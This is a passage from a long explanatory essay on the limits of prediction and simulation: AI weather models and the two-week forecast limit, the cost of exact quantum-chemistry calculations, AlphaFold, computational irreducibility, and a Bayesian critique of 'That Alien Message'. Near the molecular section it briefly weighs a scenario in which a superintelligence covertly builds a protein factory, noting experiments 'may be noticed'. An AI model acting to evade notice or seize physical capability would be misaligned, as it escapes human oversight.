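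Learned models are also more accurate by the usual scores. According to Selz and Craig, Pangu-Weather, released in 2023, was the first to slightly outperform ECMWF's physical model. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models now surpass physical ones on standard measures for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. They improved because training on decades of weather data gave them better rules, at least for the large patterns that the scores emphasise. Their speed did not directly cause the improvement, and neither did better information about the current weather, since they start from the same estimates of it as the physical models.

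The scores also favour learned models in one respect. Most are trained to minimise squared error, and when it is unclear whether a storm will pass to the north or the south, a model can reduce that error by forecasting a weak storm over both. This makes its forecasts smoother than real weather, though the size of the effect varies between models. Vonich and Hakim cite a test in which GraphCast's ten-day forecasts had only 7% less variation than the real weather, but Selz and Craig found that FourCastNet, another learned model, had too little energy at scales below about 2,000 km.

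Speed matters more for ensembles because they need many runs. An ensemble of 50 runs has a 36% chance of missing weather that has a 2% chance of occurring. In an ensemble of 1,000, that weather would appear about 20 times, which is enough to estimate how likely it is. Google DeepMind's GenCast is well suited to large ensembles because it produces a different plausible forecast for each random number its user supplies. Ensembles can also forecast further ahead than single forecasts because averaging cancels out some of the random error, though it can't correct an error that all the runs share. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that physical ensembles can forecast about 23 days ahead.

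### Fitting a forecast to weather that has already happened

Vonich and Hakim wanted to know whether some other starting state would have let GraphCast see further. They took 732 start times, midnight and noon on every day of 2020, a year that was not in the model's training data. For each one they ran a forecast from the ERA5 starting state and measured its error against the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the network to find how each number in the starting state had affected the error, and changed every number slightly in the direction that reduced it:

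new start = old start − η × ∂L/∂(start)

Here L is the forecast's total error and η sets the size of the change. They repeated this step, called gradient descent, hundreds of times. To make the search easier, they fitted the first two days, then the first five, and so on, adding three days at a time up to 14. Each search could adjust about ten million numbers.

Ten days ahead, forecasts from the adjusted starting conditions had on average 86% less squared error than the original forecasts, and the reduction ranged from 77% to 91% across start times. The adjustments were no bigger than typical errors in estimates of the current weather.

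For 61 of the start times, one every six days, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days, the longest period the processor's memory could hold. The resulting forecasts' correlation with the real weather stayed at or above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and at 33 days it was still higher than the original forecasts' by a statistically significant margin.

These results are hindcasts, which are forecasts of a past period made with knowledge of the outcome. The search used the weather of the following weeks to choose a starting state that would lead to it. Similarly, a film of twelve bounces on the pinball table would reveal the ball's starting position to within about an atom's width, because only starts in that narrow range lead to that route, but the film can't be made before the launch.

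Waiting for the observations would not help either. After the 32-day fit, the error on day 15 was about as large as that of an ordinary forecast on day 5. A forecaster who had already seen those fifteen days of weather could forecast much more accurately by starting again from the latest measurements. Weather centres already fit their starting states to observations in a similar way, but only to those available at the time.

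On average, the adjustment strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Separate evidence from weather balloons suggests that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. This average adjustment might be usable in advance, but when Vonich and Hakim added it alone to each start, the error fell by just 1 to 2% over 30 days. Nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each start time, and most of those had little in common with the changes needed a day or two later. Vonich and Hakim say their result proves that such starting states exist, but that finding them in real time remains an open problem.

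Even the claim that good starts exist needs qualifying, because a start that works well for GraphCast might be wrong in a way that cancels the model's own errors. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starts to Pangu-Weather. Pangu's forecasts improved most at four days ahead, where their error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the difference arises because Pangu takes only one of the two adjusted moments as input and doesn't use vertical wind. But a start that was closer to the truth should help any good model, so much of the 62% probably came from correcting for GraphCast's errors. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models and suggested that model error hardly mattered, but the larger sample overturned that conclusion.

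### Whether a learned model can reveal the limit

Selz and Craig tested whether learned models reproduce the butterfly effect. They ran six such models from five starting states for 26 June 2021 that differed by only a thousandth of today's uncertainty about the atmosphere's state, and ran ICON from similar states for comparison. In ICON's highest-resolution version, the energy of the differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly where it was raining.

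No learned model behaved this way. In Pangu-Weather and the much larger Aurora, the differences grew slowly from the beginning, and shrinking the starting error could extend the forecasts indefinitely. GraphCast did show fast early growth, but it was spread evenly over the globe instead of following the rain. Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise, probably from rounding errors in the graphics processors. When they ran FourCastNet and the hybrid model NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. ICON indicated a limit of 12 to 13 days at every resolution they tested.

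Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data. The estimates of past weather from which these models learn contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test. A model cannot learn what happens to tiny disturbances from records in which those errors hide them. This explains why quite different network designs all failed, and why the failure does little harm to daily forecasts, whose errors are also large. Selz and Craig used only one start date, but their explanation would apply to any other.

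Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion from the model's lack of a butterfly effect. They suggest that this lack may be realistic, because small-scale errors may affect the large patterns only weakly. Their forecasts, made from adjusted starting conditions, matched the real atmosphere for a month. They argue that no starting conditions should have produced such a long match if storms scrambled the large patterns within two weeks.

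However, a chaotic system magnifies deliberate changes as well as errors, so a search that knows the target and can adjust ten million numbers may steer GraphCast along the real weather's path without finding the real starting state. Vonich and Hakim reply that the search could adjust only 1.6% as many numbers as it had to match, and that running it ten times longer hardly reduced the error further, which suggests that it could not fit just any target. But weather maps six hours apart are very similar, so the 128 maps in a 32-day fit contain far less independent information than that percentage implies. The smaller gains in Pangu also suggest steering. Physical models are the better guide on this question because they at least simulate the processes in dispute.

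### Realistic weather that is not a forecast

Learned models can simulate plausible weather for much longer than they can predict the actual weather. Lehmann and colleagues ran nine of them through two simulated years from 1 January 2021, feeding each model's output back into it 2,920 times. FourCastNet's values began to explode after 8 days and GraphCast's after 9 to 15 months, depending on the variable. Pangu's values stayed within bounds, but the model settled into a state that no longer changed with the seasons. Aurora produced plausible weather and a normal seasonal cycle for the full two years.

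Aurora's stability depended little on starting from real weather. It produced realistic weather even when the researchers started it from a picture of a cat. When they gave it the real weather of 1 January but labelled the date 1 June, it switched to summer temperatures within days. Lehmann and colleagues found no sign that it was replaying stored sequences from its training. It had learned what weather looks like at each time of year, which is useful for studying the climate, but a two-year run of this kind does not predict whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

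### A ceiling set by sunlight

Wei Zhang (not the Zhang of the 2019 study) and Zoltan Toth estimated a much longer limit, 129 days give or take 7, without tracking errors. According to Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?*, they reason that if the atmosphere were sealed off and followed exact laws, it would keep all the information about its starting state, and a perfect forecaster could predict it forever. But sunlight constantly adds energy, and the quantum details of the incoming light are random and unknowable. This noise destroys information at the smallest scales first, then gradually affects larger ones. Zhang and Toth assume that nothing is predictable once sunlight has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere.

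A rough calculation gives a similar number. About 10,000 kg of air lies above each square metre of ground. Air has a heat capacity of around 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree and an average temperature of around 250 degrees above absolute zero, so the air above each square metre holds about 2.5 billion joules. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, which would take about 120 days to replace that energy.

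The estimate's weak point is its assumption that energy and information disappear together, which Toth says came to them "intuitively". Most of the atmosphere's energy is heat that never becomes wind, so the time needed to replace it all is a poor guide to how long the pattern of winds stays predictable. Ordinary chaos could also make the pattern unpredictable long before sunlight did. Even if the estimate is right, only part of the 129 days would be useful. Zhang and Toth add at most 57 days of skilful forecasts to today's 14, followed by a similar period in which the skill would be too small to detect in today's forecasts.

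### What is still in dispute

Researchers on both sides agree that forecasts have not yet reached any natural limit. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect will become the main problem once starting errors fall to about a tenth of today's. Until then, the large errors in the starting conditions matter more. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly concluded that forecasts of weather between about 10 and 1,000 km across may often be limited by large-scale errors rather than by errors spreading up from the smallest scales. Nobody in this debate claims that a single thunderstorm can be predicted weeks ahead.

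Researchers disagree about whether the forecast limit for large weather patterns is close to two weeks. The review of the limit's history treats two weeks as a hypothesis rather than a universal ceiling, according to San Diego State University's summary. The simulations that support the figure are the best available, but they share assumptions about how small storms affect large weather systems. To challenge the figure convincingly, researchers would need to find better starting states using only the observations available at the time, and then produce useful single forecasts well past day 15, which Vonich and Hakim have not done.

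A superintelligence could make progress on this problem with today's instruments by getting more out of existing observations and building better models. Cutting the starting error by 20% would add a day to the forecast. Cutting it tenfold would probably take many more measurements, since no calculation can recover the state of air that nobody observed. If Zhang and colleagues are right, that tenfold cut would add up to five days, and further cuts would add only hours. If Vonich and Hakim are right, a superintelligence might then forecast the broad pattern of highs and lows a month ahead, but not whether a particular town would get a thunderstorm.

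## What it costs to simulate molecules exactly

The main obstacle to simulating molecules exactly is the amount of calculation. In pinball, the ball's path is easy to calculate, but a player can't measure its starting position precisely enough. Chemists have less to measure, because all water molecules contain the same particles, and physicists have known the law that governs their electrons, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926. But solving the equation exactly for all except the smallest molecules would take more computing than any machine could do.

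### Why each particle doubles the work

Some particles can point either up or down, like tiny magnets. Two such particles have four possible combinations, three have eight, and N have 2ᴺ. An exact quantum description needs a separate number for each combination, because the particles can be in all of them at once to different degrees. The square of each number's size is the probability of finding the particles in that combination. In everyday physics, the particles would be in only one combination, and N entries would be enough to record it.

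If the particles had never interacted, two numbers for each would be enough, or 2N in total. But interactions can link particles so that, for example, two always point in opposite directions, though either may be the one pointing up. Separate descriptions cannot express this, because if each particle could be up independently of the other, both could be up together. An exact description of N interacting particles therefore needs all 2ᴺ numbers.

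Engineers run into this doubling when they simulate quantum computers, whose basic units, qubits, have two states. A typical laptop can simulate about 30 qubits, according to SciTechDaily. On JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, one chip can hold 34 qubits if it uses all its memory. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) calculates that 48 qubits need 16,384 of JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) reports a record of 50 qubits, which would have needed about 18 million gigabytes of memory without data compression.

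Electrons in a molecule cause the same problem. Chemists describe them with a set of orbitals, each of which can hold one electron of each spin, and an exact calculation needs a number for every way of filling them. In the crudest standard description, propane has 23 orbitals for 13 electrons of each spin. The electrons of one spin can be placed in 1,144,066 ways, so all the electrons together can be placed in 1.3 × 10¹² ways. The exact calculation for propane held the record for some time and took 256 computing nodes almost five days, according to *Go Green* (2024). Butane has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogens than propane, but about 11,000 times as many arrangements.

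*Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (2025) describes a record-setting calculation on a single magnesium atom, which has 12 electrons. The calculation included more than 10¹⁵ arrangements of the electrons and used 1,500 nodes for 8.6 hours. Even this result is exact only for the chosen set of orbitals. A finer set would give a more accurate answer but would take much more computation.

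### The best possible one-kilogram computer

Better hardware would not help much with exact calculation. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out the most that a one-kilogram computer could do under the known laws of physics. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the time is shorter when the system has more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If all of the kilogram's mass became usable energy, the limit would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In a year the computer could perform

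5.4 × 10⁵⁰ × 3.2 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ ≈ 2¹⁹³ operations

That is enough to process each number in the description of 193 two-state particles once. A two-kilogram computer could do this for 194 particles, and a computer with the mass of the Earth could do it for 275.

Memory would run out sooner. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume can store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Even at one bit per number, which is far too few for a useful calculation, that is enough for only 104 particles.

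Nobody expects to build this machine, whose memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Lloyd calculates that clearing its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He finds it more plausible to build a computer that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in ordinary matter, which he estimates could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That computer could handle 157 particles in a year. The plasma machine is about 50 billion times faster but could handle only 36 more particles in the same time.

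A superintelligence would face the same limit if it tried to keep every number, so it would have to find out which ones it could omit, as chemists already do.

### Approximations that chemists use

Most of the numbers have almost no effect on the answer. An electron responds mainly to the electrons near it, so a calculation can include nearby electrons in detail and approximate the distant ones. Coupled cluster theory, one of the most accurate practical methods, also builds complicated rearrangements of many electrons out of simpler ones that involve a few at a time. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of it to chains of up to 120 carbon atoms, in the same chemical family as propane and butane. The computation required grew almost in proportion to the length of the chain. For chains of up to 20 carbons,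 where the results could be compared with laboratory measurements, the error per carbon stayed about the same as the chains got longer.

Density functional theory, or DFT, takes less computation and is much more widely used. It replaces the full description of the electrons with their density, a single number at each point in space. In principle, the density determines the exact lowest energy. But the formula for calculating that energy includes a term for the interactions between electrons whose exact form is unknown, so chemists choose among many approximations to it, called functionals.

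A DFT calculation with a simple functional takes time proportional to the cube of the number of electrons. GW, a more accurate method that physicists often use after DFT, takes time proportional to the fourth power. The table assumes a computer that takes one minute to simulate 100 electrons with the simple functional and 100 minutes with GW.

| Electrons | Simple functional | GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
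| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

With a thousand times more computing power, the simple functional could treat 10 times as many electrons, and GW could treat 5.6 times as many. An exact calculation could include ten more two-state particles.

Extra computing power does not correct a bad functional. For example, the simplest functional often gives a band gap that is wrong by a factor of two or more. The band gap is the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it helps determine the colour of an LED. GW is much more accurate, but in a 2006 comparison by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, even the full version was off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

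Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move by treating each atom as a ball, calculating the forces on it from its neighbours, moving it a tiny distance and repeating. The computation needed for each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, if the program handles distant forces efficiently. The difficulty is the number of steps, because chemical bonds vibrate so fast that a step can usually cover only about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulating one millisecond therefore takes about 500 billion steps. Most versions use simple formulas for the forces and a fixed list of bonds, so they cannot simulate chemical reactions. Calculating the forces with DFT makes reactions possible to simulate, but every step then takes far more computation.

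### What a quantum computer would and would not change

A quantum computer could represent N two-state particles with N qubits, because qubits also obey quantum mechanics. That would remove the memory problem. The computer could estimate a quantity such as a molecule's lowest energy, but it would not give the user all 2ᴺ numbers, because measuring the qubits yields only one combination per run.

The standard quantum method for finding that energy needs a starting guess that resembles the molecule's lowest-energy state. If S measures the resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, the computer must repeat the calculation about 1/S² times. A good guess usually comes from an ordinary computer. Lee and colleagues point out that if an ordinary computer can find a good enough guess, it may also be able to find the energy. They found no evidence that quantum computers have an exponential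 advantage on typical problems of this kind. They did not rule out smaller speedups, which could still be valuable, and they did not study how molecules change over time.

The usual test case is the iron-molybdenum cofactor of nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A standard model of this cluster of atoms takes 152 qubits. Writing out their full state would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ numbers, far more than Lloyd's computer could store. Researchers had therefore suggested the problem was beyond ordinary computers, and earlier attempts were off by around 63 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Chemists usually aim to be within 1 kcal/mol, because at room temperature an error that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed of the reaction about fivefold.

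In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) reached roughly that accuracy on ordinary computers. They realised that each of the cluster's low-energy states is fairly simple, and that the hard part is finding the lowest of the many candidates. They started with 78,750 arrangements of the electrons, chose 840 using a method that needs little computation, then narrowed those to three in stages using more demanding methods. The largest set of calculations took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. On their more cautious estimate, the resulting energy is accurate to within 1.25 kcal/mol.

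The same work also made the problem easier for quantum computers. The best simple guess that Lee and colleagues had tried had an S² of about 10⁻⁷, so a quantum computer would have needed around ten million repetitions. Zhai and colleagues' guess has an S of up to 0.45, or an S² of about 0.2, so about five repetitions could be enough.

Their result relies on extrapolating from the calculations they could run. Their lowest proven upper limit on the energy is almost 9 kcal/mol above their estimate. They calculate that reducing the gap to 1 kcal/mol without extrapolating would take 23 hours on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, if the program used the machine with perfect efficiency. A recent estimate for a future quantum computer is 8.6 hours.

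The model also leaves out much of the real enzyme. When Zhai and colleagues added more electrons, they had to use a method that takes less computation, and its energy differences between states could be off by about 5 kcal/mol, too much to tell which state has the lowest energy. DFT is even less reliable for this cluster because its results depend heavily on the choice of functional. Most earlier DFT studies had missed a family of low-energy states. Finding the lowest energy is also only the first step in working out how the enzyme makes ammonia.

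### AlphaFold and the value of measured answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Simulating the folding atom by atom can take hundreds of billions of steps. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the final shapes of many proteins without simulating the folding. In a competition that used structures not yet made public, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom.

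AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades. It also compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives. If two distant places on the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change in one then has to be matched by a change in the other.

AlphaFold is the strongest evidence that an answer can be within reach even when the physics calculation is hard. It avoids most of the calculation by predicting only where the atoms end up, not how they get there. It also depended on a vast amount of laboratory work to measure structures, each of which records the result of a folding process that nobody had to simulate. Most new kinds of molecular machine have no such archive of measurements.

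Other learned models replace slow calculations rather than experiments. Some predict the energy and forces that DFT would give, thousands of times faster. In 2025 Meta and its partners released OMol25, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations for training such models. The trained models can simulate far more atoms for far longer than DFT can, but they reproduce the errors of the functional used to compute their training data.

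Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, uses a neural network as the functional itself, trained largely on more accurate calculations for small molecules. On a standard test of the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, its average error was about 1 kcal/mol, and it needed about as much computation as simpler functionals. Most of the training molecules contained only light elements, so this error is a poor guide to its accuracy on a cluster of iron atoms like nitrogenase's.

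Learned models are less reliable on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data. In 2025 Deng and colleagues reported that three widely used models of materials systematically underestimated the forces on atoms far from their resting positions, because the training examples mostly showed atoms near those positions. The error was consistent enough that a little extra training data corrected much of it.

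The same year, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models, which predict how small molecules attach to proteins. They replaced the amino acids that hold a small molecule in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what held the molecule there. The models still put it in the same pocket. The models had apparently learned where such molecules usually sit, but not enough of the physics that holds them there. Such models are weakest at predicting when a design will fail, which a designer of new proteins needs to know.

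### Processes that have no shortcut

AlphaFold skips the steps of folding, and astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes allow no such shortcut, a property he named computational irreducibility. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he reasons that a shortcut requires a computation more sophisticated than the process itself. Some physical systems can act as general-purpose computers, able to run any program. No computer is more sophisticated than these, so no general method can predict all their behaviour in fewer steps, which leaves only "direct simulation or observation".

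Wolfram's proven examples of irreducibility are mostly artificial, and he concedes that the known ways of building a computer out of a physical system are "arcane". He suggests that irreducibility is common in nature but does not prove it. Even when a system is irreducible and a simulation can't skip steps, a computer may take those steps faster than the real system does. Weather models, for example, calculate the weather step by step and still run far ahead of it. But a large molecule often settles into its shape long before a detailed simulation would, so it can be quicker to make the molecule and measure it.

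Wolfram's argument applies to predicting every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether there might still be shortcuts for coarser predictions in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They studied rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

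Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and gave each block a single value, discarding the other detail. The method works if running the original rule and then grouping gives the same result as grouping first and then running a new rule on the blocks. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. They divided its cells into threes and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Anyone can therefore work out, without running either rule, that a row of 100 blocks of value 1 loses one block at each end at every step and vanishes after 50 steps, or 150 steps of the original rule.

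Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules. They do not know whether the other 16 have none or whether the search needed more computing power. Their result shows that irreducibility does not rule out prediction, but the predictable features may not be the ones anyone cares about. For example, Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that has been proved irreducible, and the fully predictable version of it that Israeli and Goldenfeld found only tracks the pattern 01010, which can be present at the start but never appears again. They admit that this is trivial.

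In chemistry, averages are often enough. Engineers predict the pressure of air in a tank from its temperature and volume without following any of its molecules. Other properties depend on fine detail that an average leaves out. For example, swapping one amino acid can stop an enzyme from working.

### Whether calculation alone could produce new technology

Some forecasts about superintelligence assume that it could design a complicated new technology on a computer that works the first time it is built. In one well-known scenario, it orders custom proteins by post, and they assemble into a tiny factory that builds more advanced machines. A computational physicist who works on band gaps has argued that this is very unlikely. If the best practical methods cannot guarantee a band gap to within 1%, he reasons, they will not reliably predict how an entirely new molecular machine will behave, let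 alone one that has to build another. Even with an exact solution for pure silicon, physicists would need to know the impurities and temperature of a particular lump to calculate its band gap.

Critics of this argument point to AlphaFold, which succeeded where direct simulation had seemed hopeless. They also note that a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter. Nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest route through every large set of cities, but there are fast methods that guarantee a route at most 50% longer. Nitrogenase is further evidence for the critics' view, because Zhai and colleagues succeeded by noticing that its states were simpler than they could have been. A superintelligence would probably find more such regularities, and today's functionals are unlikely to be the best possible.

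A designer can also choose parts whose behaviour is predictable, as engineers prefer to do. A molecular designer could reuse proteins that already work in living cells. The designer also doesn't need to predict every candidate accurately. Materials scientists already use rough calculations to discard most of a list of thousands, run more careful calculations on the rest, and then make a few in the laboratory.

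These replies are convincing arguments against the idea that the computation needed to simulate physics would keep a superintelligence close to human ability, but they are much weaker support for the claim that it could manage without experiments. Suppose a project has five stages, each with an 80% chance of working as calculated. The chance that all five work the first time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the designer can test each stage and try again after a failure, the project will almost certainly succeed, after an average of just over six trials. Better models would reduce the number of trials, but each trial would still take as long as the chemistry does, and someone may notice it.

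## What can be inferred from three frames of a falling apple

Chemists know the law that governs electrons but often cannot carry out the calculation. An agent that can calculate without limit but has seen almost nothing has the opposite problem. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, explains gravity as a curvature of space and time instead of a force. Yudkowsky allowed that the superintelligence might still consider Newton's mechanics more likely at that stage. He added that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

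The claim is the moral of a short story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, and astronomers record the changes as ones and zeros. The signal stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. The bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, physicists have two leading theories: the grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or the state of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the leading automaton theories. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the physicists have to make major changes to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

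Yudkowsky wrote the story to show that people could learn much more from their data than they do. But the physicists learn very little from the later grids, because by then the theories they haven't ruled out predict the same next grid.

### Thinking of a theory and having evidence for it

An agent can think of a theory before it has any evidence for it. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, decades before Einstein used it in general relativity. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would also invent such mathematics, and would therefore include general relativity in its list of possible explanations for the apple's fall. That is plausible, but the list could be very long. In a 2023 reply, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, points out that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without deducing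 them. Titotal interprets Yudkowsky as making the stronger claim that the frames would make Newton's gravity very probable and general relativity reasonably probable.

Bayes' rule shows what the stronger claim would require. An agent comparing two theories updates its odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the frames under theory A) / (chance of the frames under theory B)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. An agent that starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 for general relativity against Newton's theory would still have those odds after a million such frames. The stronger claim therefore depends on what odds the agent should start with, and on whether the theories disagree about any pixel.

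### Weighing every program by its length

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed a general way to set the starting odds. Solomonoff induction treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight. The reasoner runs all the programs and discards any whose output contradicts the data so far. The total weight of the programs that fit the data x is

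M(x) = sum of 2^(−L) over every program whose output begins with x

The chance that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Suppose the data are a thousand alternating zeros and ones. A program that prints "01" over and over might be 50 bits long, while one that stores the sequence digit by digit needs more than 1,000 bits. The short program has at least 2⁹⁵⁰ times as much weight, so the reasoner expects the pattern to continue.

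AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, uses the same weights to choose actions. For each possible plan, it averages the reward over all the programs that fit its observations. It then takes the first step of the best plan and repeats this after the next observation. Neither method can run on a real machine, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce more output. Even with a limit on running time, there are too many programs to try. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, with about 2¹⁹³ operations a year, could not list every 200-bit program in a year. A real superintelligence would need a more efficient way to find good theories.

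Physical laws are short, which gives Yudkowsky's claim some support. Einstein's equations for gravity fit on one line, and defenders of the claim guess that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte of code, or 8,000 bits. A webcam frame of a million pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds 24 million bits. If an 8,000-bit program described the whole world, the guarantee for Bayesian reasoners would limit the extra penalty for not knowing that program to 8,000 bits, about 1/3,000 of the bits in one frame.

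However, the program has to produce the webcam's pixels, so besides the law of gravity it must describe where the camera is, how it turns light into numbers, and what the apple and the background look like. Even defenders of the claim have guessed that this part takes about a megabyte, a thousand times as much as the laws. A program that ignored physics and drew a red disk lower in each frame might be much shorter. If it were a million bits shorter, general relativity would start with 2^(−1,000,000) times the disk program's weight, and would have to predict the frames better by a million bits to make up the difference.

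The defenders' best reply is that a program that runs a whole universe does not need to describe everything in it separately. If the laws produce stars, planets and apple trees, the program only has to specify where to look, and picking out one star among 10²² takes about 73 bits. It would need more bits to record any chance events that led to this particular apple. But as the video went on, the same laws would also account for the grass, the shadows and the weather, while the drawing program would need new code for each. The universe program would probably be shorter for a long and varied video, but nobody knows the two programs' lengths well enough to say which is shorter for three frames of an apple.

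### What the pixels could show

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene. An apple that starts to fall at the first frame drops about 5 pixels by the second and about 16 more by the third, so its speed has increased by about 11 pixels per frame. The agent has therefore measured the apple's acceleration, even though it does not know how long a frame lasts or how wide a pixel is.

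Two frames would give only a speed. Three are enough to calculate an acceleration, but testing whether it is constant takes a fourth, because some constant acceleration fits any three heights. The claim in the LessWrong wiki's summary of the story, reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, is more modest than Yudkowsky's: a huge team of experts could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Even that would require clues other than the apple's position, such as motion blur.

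The shape of a bent blade of grass depends on the ratio of its weight to its stiffness, so a heavy, stiff blade and a light, floppy one can bend in exactly the same way. As titotal notes, the picture does not show the grass's mass, its density or the structures inside it that keep it upright.

To support Newton's theory of gravity, the frames would have to show that masses attract each other. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. Each accelerates towards the other at

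Gm/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s²

The figure in the post is about ten times too small, but even with the correction, a webcam could not detect the apples' attraction. In the 0.45 seconds it takes to fall a metre, each apple moves sideways by about a fortieth of the width of an atom. A video of two apples falling side by side with no visible attraction rules out a strong attraction between them, but it is what Newton's theory predicts if the attraction is weak. The post therefore goes too far in arguing that the video is evidence against Newton's gravity.

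Newton's theory also predicts that gravity gets stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre. Gravity is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre. The apple starts about 6.4 million metres from the centre, so gravity increases by about 2/6,400,000, or 3 parts in 10 million, over a one-metre fall. The apple ends up 0.00005 mm lower than it would under constant gravity. The effects that distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory are smaller still. For example, general relativity predicts that a clock at the top of the metre runs faster than one at the bottom by about one part in 10¹⁶.

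| Effect | Size over a one-metre fall | Size in pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fall itself | 1,000 mm | 1,000 |
| Air resistance | about 3 mm | 3 |
| Gravity getting stronger on the way down | 0.00005 mm | 0.00005 |
| Sideways pull of the other apple | 0.000000003 mm | 0.000000003 |

An agent can measure movements smaller than a pixel by averaging many videos. But even if each video fixed the apple's position to a tenth of a pixel, the agent would need more than 10¹⁵ videos, or about 20 million years of footage, to reduce the error to the size of the shift caused by the sideways pull. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger than the attraction. Averaging also works only if such disturbances are random. The air flowing around two apples might push them together slightly every time, and the agent could not tell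 this from gravity.

Air resistance also hides the change in gravity with height. Air resistance grows with the square of the apple's speed, and for an apple dropped from rest, the square of the speed is proportional to the distance fallen. The increase in gravity is proportional to the same distance. The two effects therefore change the apple's motion in almost exactly the same pattern, but air resistance works in the opposite direction and is about 50,000 times larger, so filming the same drop with a million times as many frames would not separate them.

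### Other explanations for the same fall

An agent that has never seen the Earth from outside could explain the fall in many ways. titotal suggests that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, that the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or that objects might naturally accelerate. titotal also argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, counts against Newton's theory here, because it requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Solomonoff's rule does not support this argument, because it penalises long descriptions, not large objects, and a number like 10²⁵ takes only a few dozen bits to write. But Newton's theory predicts the pixels no better than a rule that everything accelerates downwards, so the frames give no reason to prefer it.

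The post's pictures of an apple and a field of grass are computer graphics, and the code behind them includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. titotal adds that anyone simulating a falling apple would use the simplest physics that worked, to save time and energy. Defenders answer that Solomonoff's rule counts only a program's length, not its running time, and that graphics software may be longer than the laws of physics. They are right about the rule, but the pictures still show that an image of an apple does not guarantee any particular law of gravity.

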